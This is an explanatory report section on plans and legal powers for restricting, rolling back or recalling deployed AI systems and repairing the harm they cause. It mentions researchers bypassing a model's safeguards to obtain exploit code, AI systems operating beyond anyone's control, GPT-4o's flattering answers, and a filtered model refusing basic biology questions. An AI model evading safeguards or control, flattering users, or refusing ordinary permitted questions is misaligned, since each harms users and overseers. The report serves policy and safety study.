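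## Response plans and legal powers to withdraw AI systems

The Dutch tax authority could withdraw its risk model years before the government could compensate the affected families. Researchers and governments have since published plans for responding when an AI system fails, and some authorities can now order a company to withdraw a system. Most of these plans and powers deal with the system and include little about repairing the damage it caused.

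### A plan for restricting a deployed model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out one of the first detailed plans for dealing with a dangerous AI model that is already in use. It covers models that stay on the developer's servers and that customers reach over the internet. The plan adapts US government guidance on computer security incidents and has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The company lists possible threats, decides what evidence should trigger a response and who may order it, and agrees on fallbacks with its customers.
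2. **Monitoring.** Staff watch for dangerous behaviour in tests, user reports and the news.
3. **Execution.** The company alerts the authorities, restricts the model and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
4. **Recovery.** The company repairs and tests the model before restoring it, informs customers, considers refunds and investigates why it missed the problem.

The company's restrictions range from blocking particular users or capping how often people use the model to removing features, banning high-stakes uses or shutting the model down. The plan also specifies who has the authority to act. In one of its hypothetical cases, the head of the security team shuts a model down at 5 AM while the chief executive is asleep. Knight Capital's staff had no such guidance when their router was flooding the stock exchanges with orders.

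In another hypothetical case, a company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, which makes autonomous agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers such as emergency services, then lifts it several months later. The planned response does not address the damage to the country.

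O'Brien and colleagues recognise the gap in their example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. If the user has already circulated the design, the company can stop others from doing the same, but it cannot contain the first incident. The recovery stage provides refunds for customers who lost service, but not for people the model harmed. The researchers were also unsure whether restricting a model would help against harms that never appear as a clear incident. Many harmful feedback loops cause this kind of harm because they build up gradually.

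*AI incident response plans*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, recommends addressing immediate harm first, then pausing the system and switching to temporary alternatives. This order makes sense if somebody is in danger, but if a feedback loop is still running, the damage grows while staff attend to the immediate harm. The plan's recovery stage covers only the repaired model.

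### Rolling back software and self-updating agents

Under Statement 36 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agencies should prepare a rollback strategy that limits data corruption. They should also test a new version's health before sending it traffic. If a predefined critical failure occurs, software should automatically restore the last stable version. People decide what to do about other failures.

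This protects an agency's data and services but does not repair harm outside them. Automatic rollback also works better for sudden failures than for slow feedback loops. For example, a fraud model that selects slightly more of the same families each year may never cross the threshold for a rollback. Knight's experience also shows that an earlier version can be dangerous if the inputs have changed since it last ran.

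Rollback is harder for AI agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools. According to Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, a complete recovery package may have to include:

- the earlier configuration
- the versions of the tools and interfaces it used
- the settings that switched features on and directed requests
- information on whether the old version can read the current memory
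- any steps needed to convert data back.

If an agent reorganises its customer notes into a new format, the old version of the agent may be unable to read them. To return to that version, the operator needs either a saved copy of the old notes, which would lack everything the agent had learned since, or a tested way to convert the new ones.

The operator also has to know which version is worth restoring. If every update may be 1 point worse than the previous version on some ability, 20 updates can lose 20 points without failing a test. Lonkar therefore compares each update with a fixed reference version and requires a separate test before anyone replaces the reference. The total loss since the first reference then cannot exceed

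ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

where ε is the loss allowed relative to the current reference, and each ρ is the loss allowed at one change of reference. If ε is 2 points and the operator has changed the reference three times, allowing 1 point each time, the limit is 5 points. This guarantee holds with a confidence level that the operator chooses, provided that each test uses fresh data from the same kind of tasks.

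The tests also need an accurate evaluator. In a simulation, harmful updates lowered performance by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an overly favourable evaluator added 0.25 to their apparent improvement. A procedure that used the evaluator's scores without correcting them accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs. A procedure that first measured the evaluator's bias accepted none, but it rejected about a third of the good updates when the samples were small. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, when users' ratings favoured flattering answers. Nobody has yet tested Lonkar's procedure on a real agent.

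Under Lonkar's plan, unlike the Australian standard, the operator should also have actions ready to compensate for whatever the agent has done in other systems. These actions address individual changes, such as an altered record, and would not restore a lost skill or a family's savings.

### Recovering from the shutdown itself

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives repairing the outside world a much larger role. The paper deals with catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Governments might have to stop these systems by shutting down data centres, communication networks or even the power supply. Recovery would then have to repair damage from both the shutdown and the AI. Gruetzemacher's priorities for recovery are government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply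 chains.

The paper proposes shutting down critical infrastructure once an incident has done about as much damage as the shutdown would do. Taken literally, this would mean waiting for a catastrophe before acting. A better test would compare the damage the shutdown would do with the further damage it would prevent.

Gruetzemacher also argues that a recovery should not be judged by speed alone. A government could restore electricity and networks quickly but concentrate control in a few hands, or leave society unable to change course later.

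Reserves of food and medicine, along with backup power, would make shutting down an AI system less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order it. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience, and it is closer to Holling's ecological resilience than to engineering resilience. Gruetzemacher identifies what to restore but doesn't give a detailed procedure or settle who would pay.

### Recall and incident reporting in the European Union

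Governments can stop some automated systems through industry-specific rules, such as trading halts or China's restrictions on AI companions. The European Union's AI Act gives authorities a more general power to do this.

Under the Act, withdrawal means preventing further supply of a system, while recall means getting it back from its users or disabling it. Taking a working system out of service is therefore a recall under EU law.

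According to *Article 79*, a guide from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a national authority evaluates an AI system that appears to present a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, under Article 79(2). If the operator does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system and must inform other countries' authorities.

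According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 82*, an authority can require a company to take corrective measures for a high-risk system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. High-risk systems include many that employers, schools, police and welfare agencies use to make decisions about people.

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to *The EU AI Act* (Data Protection Report, 2026), the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. The table follows the amended *Article 113*.

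| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including incident reports for the most powerful ones |
| 2 August 2026 | Authorities' powers to order correction, withdrawal or recall |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems |
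| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The authorities received their powers before most of the duties they enforce had taken effect, so until December 2027 they have fewer grounds for finding a violation. The procedure for compliant but risky systems is also limited until then, because the classification of systems as high-risk does not yet apply.

The delay also affects incident reporting. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. Providers usually have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for a major infrastructure failure. They must investigate the incident, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system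 in a way that could hide the cause. A company that wants to roll back quickly should therefore save a copy of the faulty version first.

Article 15 explicitly refers to feedback loops. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such loops. This could apply to a predictive policing system that retrains on arrests its own forecasts led to. The duty to prevent or limit these loops does not apply until December 2027, and none of these articles requires a company to restore what a loop changed.

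### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can make companies delete models as well as data. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models the company had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to delete algorithms built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

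The reasoning is that a company should not keep benefiting from data it obtained unlawfully. If it only had to delete the photos, it could go on selling a model trained on them. Deleting the whole model also avoids the uncertainties of machine unlearning.

Deleting an AI system does not undo the harm it has already caused. In December 2023, the FTC reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The order banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

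By then, Rite Aid had not used the system for more than three years. The order did not compensate the shoppers, and deletion could make it harder for them to prove what had happened, as with Chicago's risk scores. Deletion orders usually come from settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide whether the FTC could demand the deletion of a large general-purpose model because a small part of its training data was unlawful.

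### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government used a different power against Anthropic, an American AI company. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners who defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 PM Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models remained available.

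The directive cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Wheatley's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that presidential adviser David Sacks claimed the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei declined.

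Anthropic objected on the day of the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company argued that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also argued that withdrawing models for such reasons would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

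Anthropic later tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If that result is right, removing Fable took little away from attackers, who could use other models instead. Wheatley also reports a reason for concern besides the Amazon report. He quotes a member of the UK's AI safety institute whose team needed only hours to develop a method that made Fable give malicious answers. After two more days, the method sometimes also produced multi-step harmful actions. It was unclear whether these findings had influenced the US government.

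The documented disruption was small for a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The State of AI, a news site, reported that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model. The advisory firm Gartner judged that the immediate effect was limited because Fable had been available for only three days (*Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, 2026). Forrester's *Total Recall* found that most companies had not yet built the model into their products.

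The US government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Mythos was at first available only to US organisations that the government had approved.

Fable also came back with a new safety filter, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also stopped more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic diverted to an older model. Some users complained that Fable now performed worse and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

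### What a withdrawal after three days can show

The case shows that a government can make a company take a widely available model offline within hours, and that a restriction on some users can become a shutdown for all. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that AI companies and their customers should consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks might have let US citizens keep using the models, though with less privacy.

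An older model can also serve as a fallback at short notice, at least when customers were using it a few days earlier. After years with a new model, customers might have rewritten their software to rely on abilities the older one lacks.

The withdrawal provides almost no evidence about that kind of dependence. Fable had been in service for only about three days before it became unavailable for 19 days, so its users had little time to lose skills, dismiss staff or become attached to it. O'Brien and colleagues had pointed out the same problem in two earlier cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, so few other products depended on them.

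This case also provides little evidence about recovery in the wider sense. The government acted to prevent cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it knew of no harmful result from the technique, so there was no known damage to institutions or people to repair. The withdrawal of GPT-4o provides better evidence about attachment, as does the case of the accountants in Finland about lost skill.

### Model copies that nobody can recall

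A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's computer. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". An EU authority can order the developer to stop offering the weights, but copies already downloaded would remain. The same problem would arise if someone stole the weights.

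One reply is to keep the weights of dangerous models private and give outside researchers controlled access. If business partners need copies, their contracts can require them to obey a shutdown order. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest involving cloud companies, because most large AI services run on computers owned by these companies. They could identify customers who rent thousands of chips, keep an emergency contact for the authorities and shut down a dangerous service. This would not stop somebody from running a smaller model on their own machine.

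A drawback of keeping weights private is that one company or government controls everyone's access. An order like the one in June 2026 would not have affected a business running a downloaded model on its own servers. Whether that is an advantage depends on how dangerous the model is and how well the government uses its power.

### Customers who depend on the model

A company is less willing to withdraw a model once hospitals, banks and other software developers depend on it. Customers may leave for a competitor, and a sudden shutdown in safety-critical services could endanger people. O'Brien and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as more customers use AI for more sensitive work.

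They recommend that contracts allow emergency restrictions and require critical customers to maintain a fallback. During an incident, the developer should contact those customers first and could keep the model running for them if that is safe. It could offer other customers refunds or service credits. Guarantees of uninterrupted service should include an exception for dangerous models, so that the developer can keep one offline without breaking a contract.

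A contract can settle who is liable for a harm without preventing it. A company that builds a medical app may promise to have a backup but never test it, and the backup may have the same fault as the original model. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, the developer therefore refuses to restore any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could behave the same way.

Gartner advises customers to list every process that relies on the model and rank them by importance, how independently the AI acts, whether its actions are reversible and how hard the model is to replace. A customer may need to pause a process or return the work to people instead of accepting the provider's automatic replacement. Returning the work to people assumes that staff can still do it.

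### Unfinished and irreversible actions by agents

Switching off an AI agent can leave its work half done. An agent changing suppliers might have cancelled the old contract but not yet signed the new one. The operator needs a record of unfinished tasks as well as completed actions.

Lonkar proposes identifying irreversible actions before an updated agent can take them. The operator can require human approval for those actions, or first run the agent in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out. Less risky updates start with a small share of the work, fixed limits on what the agent may do and a named person who can stop it. The agent may not change itself during this trial, because otherwise the version in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

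Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments a day and staff discover a fault after three days. They have 30,000 payments to check if the faulty version was handling all the work, but only 300 if it was handling 1 percent in a trial. The trial leaves fewer payments to repair, though it does not make them easier to reverse. It also helps only if the fault appears while the trial is running, and a harmful loop that takes months to develop could show no sign in three weeks.

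Compensating actions also need limits. Cancelling share trades after the Flash Crash hurt some buyers who had done nothing wrong, and an agent that automatically reversed thousands of payments could do similar harm. A person should therefore approve large corrections, even if this slows them down.

### Competitors that keep their models running

A company that withdraws a model may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. If the competitor's model has the same fault, the withdrawal does little for the public. Anthropic objected to the June directive partly because other companies' models could produce the same exploit code and stayed available.

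Common rules are the most direct reply. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

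The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale could help governments treat similar models alike, but companies have an interest in making it lenient. The scale also covers only deliberate misuse, so it would not help regulators decide when to withdraw a model that erodes skills or encourages dependence.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could also share the cost of a withdrawal, as shipowners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs. If each of ten companies has a one in ten chance of losing $500 million in a given year, each could pay about $50 million a year into a common fund. Withdrawing a model would then threaten any one company less. The fund would need rules against carelessness, because a company that pays only a tenth of its own losses has less reason to avoid them. Regulators could add penalties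 for companies that keep a dangerous model running.

### Who is responsible for the repair

Several organisations may have contributed to the same harm. For example, a developer trains a model, a cloud company runs it, another firm builds a product with it, and a public agency uses that product to make decisions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that AI developers, cloud companies and regulators agree on their responsibilities and liability before an incident. They also found no clear practice for compensating the users of products built on a model.

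The EU's revised product liability law covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and some lost data. They must normally show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either point when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have helped people claim for harm caused by AI under other liability rules.

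Product liability suits faulty medical devices better than feedback loops because it does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or damage to an ecosystem that nobody owns. It would not cover the Dutch parents' debts or most of the damage that abandoned fishing rafts do to coral reefs. For such harms, somebody must decide who has to repair the damage and secure the money before the system goes into use. Researchers have proposed a deposit on fishing buoys that would do this for rafts, but none of these plans for AI includes anything similar.
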